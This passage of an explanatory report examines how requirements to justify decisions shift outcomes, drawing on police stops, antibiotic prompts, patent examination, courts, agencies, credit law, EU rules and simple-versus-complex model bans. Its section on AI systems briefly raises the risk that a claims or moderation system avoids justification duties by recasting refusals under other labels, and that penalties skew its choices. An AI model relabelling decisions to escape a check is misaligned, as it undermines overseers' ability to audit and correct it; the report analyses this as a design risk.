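Officers could also have made the hit rate look better by recording a fruitless weapon stop under another suspected crime. Mummolo looked for signs of this and found that stops fell in every crime category, whereas relabelling would have increased stops for other crimes. The hit rate among those other stops also stayed about the same. He thought it unlikely that officers had begun to hide failed stops, because concealing a stop would be riskier than admitting that it had found nothing. The results were almost identical for officers in uniform, whom the public can more easily identify and report.

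Later evidence shows that officers do leave stops undocumented. Denerstein (2025), who monitors the department for a federal court, submitted the *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk* to that court. For the study, retired judges watched body-camera recordings from spring 2022, when officers already had to file a report explaining every stop. Officers filed no report for 23% of the people they stopped in encounters they had themselves classed as stops.

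The larger gap may be in encounters that officers classed as less than a stop, such as a request for information, which need no stop report. The judges found an actual stop in 3% of a sample of 622. The department recorded about 200,000 of these encounters in two months. If the 3% holds for all of them, about 6,000 included an undocumented stop, compared with about 3,400 encounters that officers recorded as stops. The estimate is rough because it rests on about 19 encounters, but officers may have left more stops undocumented than they reported.

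The judges found 71% of unreported stops and 72% of reported ones constitutional, which suggests that officers weren't leaving stops unreported because they couldn't defend them. Some may have been avoiding paperwork, or may not have realised that a conversation had legally become a stop. In the model's terms, they were responding to the effort of justifying a stop, not to a low chance that the justification would be accepted. Supervisors accepted nearly all justifications, finding that officers lacked reasonable suspicion in 1% of reported stops, while the judges found the same in 10%.

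How easily officers could state a reason for a stop seems to have varied with how the stop began. When someone calls the police, the call supplies a reason. The judges found 11% of stops that followed a call or a witness's report unconstitutional, against 46% of those that officers started from their own observations. The judges assessed whether the grounds were good enough, not whether the person had committed a crime, so the difference doesn't mean that the officers' own suspicions were wrong more often.

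This weakens the assumption that officers will report a stop because hiding it is risky, at least where supervisors rarely check. It cannot show whether hidden stops became more common in March 2013.

A requirement can also push people towards a different action that serves the same purpose. In January 2016, Chicago's police began an agreement with the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, on the lawfulness of pedestrian stops. Hausman and Kronick (2023), in *The Illusory End of Stop and Frisk in Chicago?*, found that traffic stops rose as pedestrian stops fell, and that the police had apparently switched deliberately. The ACLU of Illinois thought this possible but noted that pedestrian stops did not fall when traffic stops rose again in 2017. Traffic stops remain hard to oversee. State law requires the police to disclose them, but Sabino (2026), in *Chicago Police Promised to 'Fix'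 Secret Traffic Stops*, found that half were still missing from reports to oversight agencies.

### Doctors who had to explain an antibiotic

Antibiotics don't help against a cold or ordinary bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested several ways to reduce this prescribing in a randomised trial with 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices. In some practices, doctors were asked for a written justification only if they ordered an antibiotic for one of these conditions. The justification would appear in the patient's record, and if the doctor left it blank, the record would note that none had been given.

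The prompt never blocked a prescription, so j was 1 in the model. The requirement could work only through the small effort of typing and the prospect of colleagues reading a weak excuse.

The rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, where doctors had taken the same short course on prescribing guidelines. About 11 points of the 18-point drop would therefore probably have happened without the prompt. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, attributes a reduction of 7 percentage points to the prompt itself (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

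In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians who had to justify prescriptions did not reduce their prescribing significantly more than the others. The rate for the same kinds of illness fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all the clinicians. The pilot was small, covering about 3,100 visits in the year of the intervention, and its results were compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm, so they don't contradict the main trial. They show how far prescribing can fall while doctors are taking part in a study, with or without a justification requirement.

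#### Did doctors change the diagnosis?

The prompt appeared only for certain diagnoses, so a doctor who wanted to prescribe an antibiotic for bronchitis could avoid it by recording sinusitis, for which an antibiotic is sometimes right. The visit would no longer count toward the inappropriate-prescribing rate, so the rate would improve even if the patient got the same pills. Researchers call this diagnostic shifting, and it is the medical version of recasting a case.

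Researchers can detect relabelling by counting prescriptions across all respiratory diagnoses, since changing a label doesn't change that total. In the pilot, the combined rate fell from 38.7% to 24.2%. Relabelling therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though the pilot couldn't establish that the prompt caused it either.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Implementing with intention* (2025) describes as well known that doctors who prescribe many antibiotics also tend to diagnose more of the conditions that justify them. It recommends judging doctors on a measure that combines respiratory diagnoses, which removes the reward for choosing a convenient one. *Improving antimicrobial prescribing for upper respiratory infections in the emergency department* looked for a shift toward diagnoses that justify antibiotics after doctors began to receive comparisons with their peers, and found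 none. But it describes running this test at the control hospitals, where doctors received no comparisons and so had no such reason to change their diagnoses. According to *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* (2026), only a few studies of this kind of feedback have checked for such a shift.

The most suggestive result comes from *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking* (2024), a study of a clinic system that made doctors select a reason for every antibiotic order. The selected reason matched the diagnosis in the patient's notes 95.2% of the time, more often than the billing codes did. Bronchitis was one of two exceptions. Its menu option carried a warning that antibiotics are typically not indicated, and the researchers think the warning may have led doctors to select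 something else. If so, these doctors recorded bronchitis in the notes but selected a more acceptable reason on the form required to place the order.

#### What happened to the patients, and after the prompt?

If a requirement makes doctors too reluctant to prescribe antibiotics, some patients with bacterial infections will go untreated and come back. Meeker and colleagues counted return visits for possible bacterial infections within 30 days among patients who had not received antibiotics. The rate was about 0.4% in the control practices and was clearly higher, at about 1.4%, only in practices that combined the prompt with comparisons between colleagues. The difference is one patient in a hundred, and a return visit doesn't prove a mistake, but the increase is in the direction in which the model predicts errors.

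Doctors partly returned to their old habits after the prompt ended. In a follow-up reported by Medical Xpress (2017), inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next year, while it fell from about 14% to 12% in the control clinics, so the gap shrank from about eight points to about two. If the prompt had taught doctors which prescriptions were unjustified, its effect should have lasted longer. The relapse seems to fit the model better, in which removing the burden of justification makes doctors readier to prescribe again. Among doctors who had been compared with their peers, the rate rose less, from 4.8% to 6.3%.

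### Examiners with less time to find a reason

In New York and in the antibiotic trial, people had to justify choosing an option that was being overused. American patent law requires examiners to justify rejecting an application, which critics think they do too rarely. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who doesn't set out a ground for rejection must grant the patent.

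In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied what happens when examiners have less time to find such grounds. Each promotion cuts an examiner's allotted hours per application by around 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 of the civil service pay scale, and 23.4 hours at GS-14. The study covered about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications that the Patent Office settled between 2002 and 2012. It compared each examiner with their earlier record. Supervisors generally assign applications within a technical field at random, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better inventions.

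Patent examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. Their grant rate was 19 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7. The difference was 9 to 14 points in analyses that adjusted for experience and other factors or followed only examiners who rose through all the grades. Grant rates jumped at promotions and eventually drifted down between them, perhaps because examiners learned to write rejections faster before the next promotion cut their hours again.

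The kinds of rejection changed too. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by citing a single earlier document that describes it. Rejecting it as obvious usually takes more work, because the examiner has to piece together several documents and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness rejections fell as a share of all rejections by 4.4 points between GS-7 and GS-14, against an overall average of 45%. Rejections because an invention wasn't useful, or wasn't the kind of thing the law allows to be patented, need no search of earlier work, and they did not fall.

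The model predicts this pattern. Here, acting means rejecting. If halving the examiner's time doubles the burden of justifying a rejection, c rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The bar for an easy rejection (j = 0.9) then rises from 0.56 to 0.61, but the bar for a hard one (j = 0.2) rises from 0.75 to 1, which would require the examiner to be certain.

The study compares only situations where rejections were harder or easier to justify. Examiners at every grade had to give reasons for rejecting, and nobody observed what they would have done without that rule. The results show that a one-sided requirement skews decisions more when reasons are harder to give, but they don't show how many bad patents the requirement causes in total.

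Time pressure can affect searching as well as writing. An examiner in a hurry may never find the document that would have shown an invention to be obvious, which leaves the examiner's p lower without changing the bar. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners supplied a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, a sign of less searching. Supervisors also check senior examiners less, but that can't easily explain the jumps at early promotions, where formal oversight stayed the same, or why obviousness rejections fell most consistently.

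It is less certain whether the extra patents were mistakes. The study assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and it includes no independent assessment of each patent. But owners were generally less likely to keep paying for patents granted after these promotions, and later patents cited them less, which suggests that the added patents were worth less than average.

### When a one-sided requirement helps

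A one-sided requirement pushes decisions in one direction, so whether it helps depends on where they started. Some deciders have an extra incentive to act. New York officers reported pressure to make enough stops, and WISeR's companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. If that incentive is worth 0.1, the decider acts whenever p is above 0.40, although the right bar is still 0.50. Adding the same requirement as before, with c = 0.05, gives the following bars.

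| Chance that the reasons pass | Bar for an unbiased decider | Bar for a decider biased towards acting |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The requirement makes the unbiased decider worse in every row below the first. It improves the biased decider in easy cases and gets the bar exactly right when j is 0.5. In the hardest cases, it moves the biased decider's bar from 0.10 too low to 0.15 too high. A requirement that corrects the overuse of an option on average can therefore still create errors in the cases that are hardest to put into words.

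Police stops that found a weapon 3.5% of the time and antibiotic prescriptions for colds were both likely overused, and requiring a justification for them seems to have done more good than harm in the short run. Patent rejections are probably not overused if critics are right that the office already grants too many patents. But requiring examiners to justify rejections also protects applicants from arbitrary refusal, and the rule's designers may accept some bad patents for that protection.

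Designers therefore need to know which option people overuse before they decide where to demand reasons. A low hit rate is useful evidence because designers can calculate it without reading the reasons. Complaint counts are much less useful because people complain about being refused but seldom about being approved.

### Demanding reasons on both sides

An obvious remedy is to require reasons for both options. If justifying inaction costs d, and a failed justification for inaction still leaves things as they are, the bar for acting becomes

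t + (c − d)/j

Only the difference in effort between justifying action and justifying inaction matters. If both take the same effort, the bar returns to 0.50 for every case, however hard the case is to articulate. If inaction takes slightly less effort to justify, with d at 0.04 and c at 0.05, the bar in a hard case is 0.55 instead of 0.75.

This restores the decider's choice but not necessarily the outcome. When j is 0.2, the checker still rejects four out of five hard-case justifications for acting, so those cases end in inaction. To fix that, the designer has to accept other kinds of reasons or provide a better fallback.

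Requiring a justification for both options also takes more work, and sometimes it makes no sense. A police officer can't explain every decision not to stop a passer-by. Where an organisation approves thousands of routine cases, the explanations may turn into stock phrases, which take almost no effort to write and so do little to balance the two options. European platforms' statements of reasons already show how quickly this can happen.

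Requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals takes less work than requiring them for every approval, but it also has less effect. If the operator asks for reasons for one approval in ten, the expected burden of approving is only a tenth of the burden of refusing, and the hard-case bar falls from 0.75 to about 0.73. Sampling has more effect if a bad approval carries a serious penalty. It also shows the operator which errors the system is letting through, which may be the better reason to do it.

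### Refusals and removals by AI systems

An AI system might have to justify removing a post or refusing a claim, but not leaving the post up or paying the claim. A language model can write a rationale in seconds for almost nothing, so c is close to zero. Under the simple model, the bar should therefore hardly move, and the requirement should act mainly as a filter. For police officers and doctors, by contrast, the effort and discomfort of explaining probably produced most of the effect.

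But developers can train a system on how often its justifications pass, and a client can pay a vendor less when they fail. Let k be the penalty for each rejected justification. The bar becomes

t + (c + (1 − j) × k)/j

If writing a justification takes no effort and a failed one carries a penalty of 0.1, it is 0.51 in an easy case and 0.90 in a hard one. A penalty for failure therefore affects cases even more unevenly than the effort of writing does, because it falls mostly on the cases whose reasons are likely to fail. CMS's financial penalty for refusals overturned on appeal works this way.

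Requiring a claims system to justify its refusals helps patients if financial incentives had pushed it to refuse too often. But if its hard-to-explain refusals were mostly correct, Medicare pays for procedures that don't help anyone. A moderation system that must justify removals can easily do so for a post with a banned word, but not for a harassing post that depends on a shared joke or a long history between two people. The harassing post is therefore more likely to stay up and harm the person it targets.

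The other risk is recasting, in which the decider avoids having to justify a decision by giving it another label. The antibiotic studies suggest that it is safer to base the requirement on what happens to the person affected than on a label the decider chooses. For example, if an insurer's system has to explain refusals but can return a claim as incomplete without explanation, returned claims should count as refusals until the patient is treated or the claim is paid.

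Operators can look for recasting by comparing how often the system used each label before and after the requirement began. They can also examine a sample of the cases that produced no justification, using a record the decider didn't write, as the retired judges did in New York.

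## How do legal duties to give reasons shape what is decided?

Police officers and doctors who had to explain their decisions had to put in more effort and felt uncomfortable. A judge who gives a reason also loses some freedom, because lawyers expect the court to follow the same reason in later cases. Agencies, lenders and online platforms have legal duties to give reasons too. How each duty affects decisions depends heavily on who reads the reasons and what happens when the reasons are poor.

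### A reason covers more than one case

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer described the burden that giving reasons places on judges in the article *Giving Reasons* (1995), and he develops the same argument from everyday examples in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He observes that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. Courts' reasons are broad in the same way. After a boy suffocated under a sand pile, a parent sued the owner, arguing that the pile was an "attractive nuisance", a hazard likely to draw children in. California's Supreme Court rejected the claim by explaining why sand piles in general are not attractive nuisances, so its reason also applied to every other sand pile in the state.

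Giving a reason also commits the person who gives it. If a man tells a friend that he donates to Oxfam because it feeds starving children, the friend may ask him to support another charity that does the same. He can refuse, but he has to point to some difference between the two charities. Similarly, because people plan around what a court has said, it is presumptively bound to decide later cases the same way, including cases whose facts it can't foresee, and a broader reason constrains the court more.

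A duty to give reasons discourages decisions that seem right only for the case at hand. Suppose a judge feels that a particular tenant who paid her rent late should keep her home. The narrowest reason the law would accept also covers nine future tenants, of whom three should keep their homes and six should not. Ruling for her would lead to six errors. Ruling against her would lead to four, including the one in her case, so it sets the better rule even though it is the wrong decision for her. This invented example shows how a duty to give reasons can move errors onto people with unusual cases even when everyone applies it sensibly.

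A court can break its commitment to a reason it has given. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred black families from buying houses. The Constitution's equality guarantee binds only the state, so the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when a court enforces it. The same reasoning would have covered many wills, contracts and trespass complaints, but Schauer notes that the Court was unwilling to apply it that broadly.

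An AI system that handles claims one at a time may not be constrained by the reasons it gave for earlier decisions unless the operator stores those reasons and tests new decisions against them.

The case at hand can also distort the reason a judge gives. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, discusses a later argument by Schauer that judges tend to treat the dispute in front of them as more typical than it is. They may then state a rule that resolves that dispute well but gives bad results in future cases. Sherwin finds this persuasive but thinks that regularly consulting earlier cases gives judges a wider view. She has no data on how much it helps.

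### Judgments that "will not write"

Judges sometimes say that a judgment "will not write", meaning that they can't produce an opinion to support it. Schauer takes the phrase as a sign that many judges sense the right outcome first and then look for legal support.

Federal judges who try a case without a jury must write down the facts they have found. In *United States v. Forness*, a 1942 federal appeal, Judge Jerome Frank said that this rule helped appeal courts, but that its more important purpose was to make trial judges careful. He wrote that a strong impression of the facts often "gives way when it comes to expressing that impression on paper."

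Frank and Schauer describe the same pressure. Frank sees a benefit, because a judge who can't write the decision down discovers that it was wrong, while Schauer describes a cost, because the decision may have been right and failed only for lack of a reason that the court would accept in other cases. Difficulty writing the judgment doesn't by itself show which of these has happened.

Giving reasons probably limits a judge's later decisions less when the reasons are findings of fact. A finding that a truck was on the wrong side of the road doesn't commit anyone in the next case, so writing it down makes the judge more careful without taking away much freedom. Even so, Frank was reporting what judges know from experience, and nobody counted how many of the impressions judges abandoned were correct.

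Judges also lose the care that comes from writing findings if someone else writes them. In *City of New York v. McLain Lines, Inc* (1945), Frank complained about findings that came substantially from the winning side's lawyers. The trial judge had filed them a month after announcing the decision, and they didn't settle the crucial disputed fact. Findings can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Findings of Fact*, an article on the purposes of findings, describes a case in which a mail truck hit a child. The trial court's only finding on liability was that it was not true that the driver had been negligent.

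### How courts ration reasons

Courts give reasons less often than their reputation suggests. Juries don't explain verdicts, trial judges rule on most objections with a single word, and the Supreme Court turns away thousands of cases a year without explanation. In *With no reason*, Zamir proposes extending this practice by letting both sides in a civil dispute agree, with the court's approval, to a ruling without reasons.

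Appeal courts have cut back on giving reasons mainly because of their workload. Schauer reports that the number of federal appeals rose by 110% between 1986 and 2008, while the number of judges rose by 15%. Some panels announce a result straight after the hearing. More often, they write a short "unpublished" opinion, which is usually available online but doesn't bind later panels. *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (2021), a study of federal appeals, put the share of unpublished decisions at 87%.

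Courts are supposed to use these short opinions for easy cases. Most easy disputes never reach an appeal court, because paying for a hopeless appeal makes little sense. Prisoners are more likely to bring such appeals, because they often have a free lawyer and an appeal offers them hope and perhaps time in the prison library. Schauer says many of the easy appeals are therefore criminal ones, and he finds no evidence that judges use short opinions out of laziness.

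But an unpublished opinion also lets a panel decide a hard case without committing itself. In *Stalking Secret Law* (2001), Merritt and Brudney examined appeals about unfair labour practices and found reversals and dissents among the unpublished decisions. These suggest that some of the cases weren't easy, but they don't prove that the judges were avoiding a commitment, since a panel can reverse an obvious mistake in a few lines.

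Courts can withhold reasons deliberately. In October 2014, the US Supreme Court declined, without explanation, to hear appeals from five states after lower courts had struck down their bans on same-sex marriage. Same-sex marriages went ahead in those states, and the Court remained free to rule either way until it decided the question in 2015. *Within the Sound of Silence* (2025) uses these cases to argue that withholding reasons can sometimes encourage democratic debate.

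Appeal courts thus try to save their full reasons for hard cases, where other courts most need guidance. An operator who wants to use reasons to catch a model's errors may instead need to save full reasons for easy cases. In the earlier worked example, a missing reason was strong evidence of error in easy cases but almost no evidence either way in hard ones.

### Experiments with judges

Frank's claim can be tested. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports experiments with serving Chinese judges, some of whom saw material designed to make them dislike a defendant. The material affected judges significantly less when they had to write down their reasons before deciding.

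That supports Frank, but making judges wait before deciding had a similar effect. The benefit may come from the extra time rather than the reasons. *Enhancing Justice* (2017), a guide to reducing bias in courts, lists opinion writing and reduced time pressure as separate remedies, but Liu's result suggests they may partly be the same remedy. Liu also found that delegating the writing, as many American judges do to their clerks, reinforced judges' biases. This fits Frank's complaint about findings drafted by lawyers.

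The order of writing and deciding probably matters. Liu's judges wrote before they decided, but a judge who drafts an opinion after a vote may already be attached to the answer.

A decision can be biased even when the opinion explaining it is well written. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges affirmed the original decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics.

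With so few judges, the true difference could be much smaller. The study also had no group of judges excused from giving reasons, so we can't tell from it whether writing reasons reduced the bias.

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges justify biased decisions. In a case where a landlord had delayed a tenant's move-in date, Chinese judges awarded the tenant more compensation when they read that the landlord had a poor moral character. The judges found support for biased decisions in vague standards, legal concepts and their reading of the facts, which is a judicial form of recasting.

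Limiting the kinds of reason that count may reduce the influence of sympathy on legal decisions. In an experiment in Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, 339 legal practitioners interpreted ambiguous rules. For example, they considered whether leaving containers of drinking water outdoors counted as littering, when the water was meant either for hikers or for drug smugglers. Sympathy affected the practitioners in two of the four cases, even when their written reasons left out the facts that had swayed them. Those told to go by the plain meaning of the text were less affected than those told to consider the lawmakers' intention or the best policy.

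The participants had no background material about intention or policy, so they had to guess at both, and sympathy could easily influence their guesses. Judges with evidence of what a law was for might do better. Requiring a strict form of reason also rules out good arguments that don't fit it, such as the argument that nobody passed a littering law to stop people leaving water in a desert.

### Do agencies stop making rules?

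American agencies must justify new regulations in court if somebody sues. Judges can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored a serious objection or explained its choice badly. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), Thomas McGarity argued that this kind of review, along with other procedures, had made rulemaking rigid, or "ossified". Agencies spent years preparing for lawsuits and left outdated rules alone. They also turned to informal guidance and case-by-case orders, which need less justification.

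*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) describes the best-known example. After courts rejected important standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in the 1970s, the agency shifted its effort from setting standards to ordering recalls. It can justify a recall by showing that cars already on the road have a defect, but to justify a standard it has to defend predictions about technology that manufacturers may not have built yet. Mashaw and Harfst thought the shift was bad for safety. If they were right, the agency had moved to an option that was easier to justify but did less good.

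Broader studies have found much less evidence of a problem. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed thousands of federal rules and found that procedural requirements did not generally stop agencies from issuing rules or slow them down much. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) followed the Interior Department's regulations from 1950 to 1990, a period in which courts began to demand fuller reasons, and again found mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification.

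These results are evidence against a general slowdown, but they can't rule out a narrower one. A count of rules gives a routine notice about a hunting season the same weight as a limit on a toxic chemical. Rules that officials never proposed don't appear in the data, which is another version of the selective labels problem.

Workplace safety is the most likely place to find an effect. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard, and 19 years in the slowest case. Officials and experts blamed the demanding court review that applies to this agency, along with other procedures and changing priorities. Court review may also have prevented some bad standards, a benefit that a measure of delay doesn't capture.

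The duty to give reasons applies more strongly when an agency changes the rules than when it leaves them alone. In 1983, in a case about requirements for airbags and automatic seat belts, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs good reasons for repealing a rule as well as for making one. Courts are far more reluctant to question an agency that never starts making a rule. Requiring reasons for change therefore tends to preserve the existing rule, or the absence of one.

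### Duties that reach automated decisions

Lawmakers have extended the legal duty to explain decisions to those made by machines. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, doubt that the duty will work the same way. They argue that it improves human decisions through social pressure, because officials think harder when others will judge their explanations. That pressure doesn't affect a model. In their view, the remaining effect of an explanation is that it can make people trust a system, whether or not it deserves trust.

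*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared human decisions with those of three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, though it did affect people's. All three models are now old. The experiments also only asked for reasons in a prompt, so they don't show what happens when training rewards a model for giving reasons that pass a check.

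The main legal duties differ in what triggers them and in what they demand.

| Duty | Trigger | What the person can get | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Refusal of credit, or another adverse action | The specific, principal reasons | 1970s |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 2018 |
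| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A seriously adverse decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 in the Act's timetable |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (EU) | Removal or restriction of a user's content | The facts, the legal or contractual ground, and any use of automation | 2023 for the largest platforms, 2024 for others |

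#### Credit in the United States

An American lender that refuses a credit application must tell the applicant the main factors that actually counted against her. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough, and the law makes no exception for complicated models. But the lender doesn't have to show that those factors were good ones. Official commentary on the regulation requires a lender to disclose a factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

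This is a duty to explain rather than a full justification requirement, because a lender's refusal takes effect without a checker having to accept the letter that explains it. The letter can still expose an error in a credit file, and a lender may avoid relying on a factor it would be embarrassed to disclose. The duty may have its main influence earlier, when lenders choose a model whose refusals they can explain.

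The duty also leaves lenders room to recast a refusal as a smaller offer. If a lender offers a smaller loan than the applicant wanted and she accepts, the law doesn't treat this as an adverse action, so the lender owes her no reasons. This is often sensible for both sides, but it means the number of refusals could fall without more people getting the credit they asked for.

#### Automated decisions in the European Union

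In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A phone company in Austria had refused the €10-a-month contract, relying on an assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

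The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. In the earlier example, where a model refused a claim because of a postcode but cited a missing scan, an honest account of what would have changed the result must mention the postcode.

These rules apply only to solely automated decisions, so a company might try to avoid them by having an employee approve each one. The Court made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rules still don't apply if an employee really reconsiders each case.

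Article 86 of the AI Act applies to some of those decisions because it doesn't require the AI system to decide alone. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and lets people request an explanation of a decision they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The proposal did not change Article 86's starting date. But an employer that bought its recruitment software can explain the software's role only if the supplier has documented it, and the documentation duties were among those to be postponed.

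Like the American credit law, Article 86 applies only when the outcome is bad for the person. The data protection rules also cover favourable decisions.

### The grounds that platforms choose

The Digital Services Act's public database is by far the largest collection of reasons, and all but small platforms must report to it. The duty to give these reasons applies mostly when a platform restricts content. If someone reports a post as illegal and the platform leaves it up, the platform must tell that person its decision and how to challenge it, but it doesn't owe them the same statement of reasons.

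Platforms almost always cite their own terms of service rather than the law, as the earlier analysis of the database found. This doesn't in itself make a reason vague, because terms can be precise. The category a platform selects is more informative. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million statements from two months. The most common categories were content outside the scope of the platform's service, illegal or harmful speech, and pornography or sexualised content.

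One of the most common grounds platforms cited was "scope of platform service", a catch-all that could cover nearly anything they didn't want to host. They also cited more informative grounds in large numbers. Whether catch-alls dominate depends on the platform, and database-wide totals mostly reflect the companies that file the most. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X did.

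The entries are also unreliable. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo and colleagues compared 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days with the companies' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all for X. They also concluded that the form only partly met the platforms' reporting needs. A catch-all entry may therefore mean that a moderator had no clear reason, that the company wanted to hide one, or that the form had no suitable box.

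None of these studies can show whether the duty changed what platforms removed. The database opened when the duty began for the largest platforms, so it has no statements from before, and it leaves out the posts that stayed up.

The Commission's revision of the form's list of categories in July 2025 allows a better test of recasting. Researchers could have people classify posts removed just before and just after the change, without showing them the platform's label. If the mix of posts stayed the same but the stated grounds shifted abruptly, the new form would be the likely cause.

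## What is lost when only models simple enough to explain are allowed?

A lender that must explain each credit refusal can make this easier by choosing a model that a person can follow. A regulator could go further and ban all other models, which researchers call black boxes because nobody can trace how they turn an applicant's details into a decision.

A ban on black-box models is a justification requirement that applies when a lender chooses its model, before any applications arrive. No individual decision fails a check or goes to a fallback, so the lender's files don't show what the ban changed. The ban can still change which applicants are affected by errors, because a simple model has to treat some people alike whom a complex model could distinguish.

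### A regulator who can read only a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator that oversees a lender. The lender builds a model to predict repayment. The regulator has a slightly different goal for that model, such as smaller gaps between ethnic groups, but can't take in the whole model. It can read only a short summary of how the scores vary, on average, with a few chosen variables.

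The regulator can ban any model that the summary doesn't describe completely, which lets it dictate every detail. Or it can allow any model and dictate only what the summary must show, which leaves the rest to the lender.

A regulator that bans complex models loses the part of its own ideal rule that is too complicated for a few variables to capture. If it allows them, it must accept any disagreement with the lender that a summary of the model fails to capture. The ban is therefore better for the regulator only if its ideal rule is easier to describe than the difference between its preferences and the lender's.

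The paper gives a hiring example, which is illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a company wants a manager's scoring model to add 10 points for a degree and subtract 2 for a gap in the CV, but the manager would rather subtract 3 for a gap. Degrees and gaps are unrelated, and the company can read only the effect of a degree. If the company requires a model that uses only degrees, the scores will be off by 2 points when comparing people with and without gaps. If it allows the manager's model, they will be off by only 1. Requiring the degree-only model would be better if the manager wanted to subtract more than 4.

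A summary that showed the effect of gaps instead of degrees would let the company remove the disagreement altogether. The most useful summary for a regulator therefore focuses on the disagreement, even if it describes the model's overall behaviour badly.

Requiring a simple model can also create disagreement about which model is best. Suppose a hospital and a software vendor agree on how likely each kind of patient is to have a disease, but the hospital sees more older patients. With plenty of data, a flexible model can give every kind of patient the right risk, so it suits them both. A simple model has to compromise between kinds of patients, and the best compromise depends on the mix of patients, so the hospital and the vendor may prefer different models. With too little data, a flexible model also has to compromise.

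### The credit study

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files. The lender's model, a combination of many decision trees, was trained on data from more than 200,000 borrowers and used 518 variables to predict whether someone would repay a credit card. It approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. It didn't use ethnicity, which the researchers estimated from names and addresses.

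The simple alternative was a linear formula with five variables, and the regulator's summaries also had five. A general summary used variables that predicted repayment well, while a targeted summary used variables that predicted whether someone belonged to an ethnic minority. The regulator fixed how the lender's scores could vary with the summary's five variables but did not restrict the rest of the model.

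| Model | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |
| Simple, designed by the lender | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple, designed by the regulator | 1.0 points | 0.1142 |

The paper's results table, reproduced here, shows that the simple models reduced the gap by 2.7 or 3.5 points, depending on who designs the model, although the introduction gives the reduction as only 1.0 point. Both simple models still left a wider gap than the constrained complex ones and predicted worse.

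In a second test, where the regulator cared only about predictions in a simulated downturn, it again did better by constraining a complex model than by requiring a simple one. Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender also gains from the constraint, but their figures support this only if the regulator designs the simple model. If the lender gives the downturn a 20% weight, as the study assumes, its average error is about 0.131 with the targeted constraint and 0.123 with a simple model it designs itself, so it might prefer a ban on complex models.

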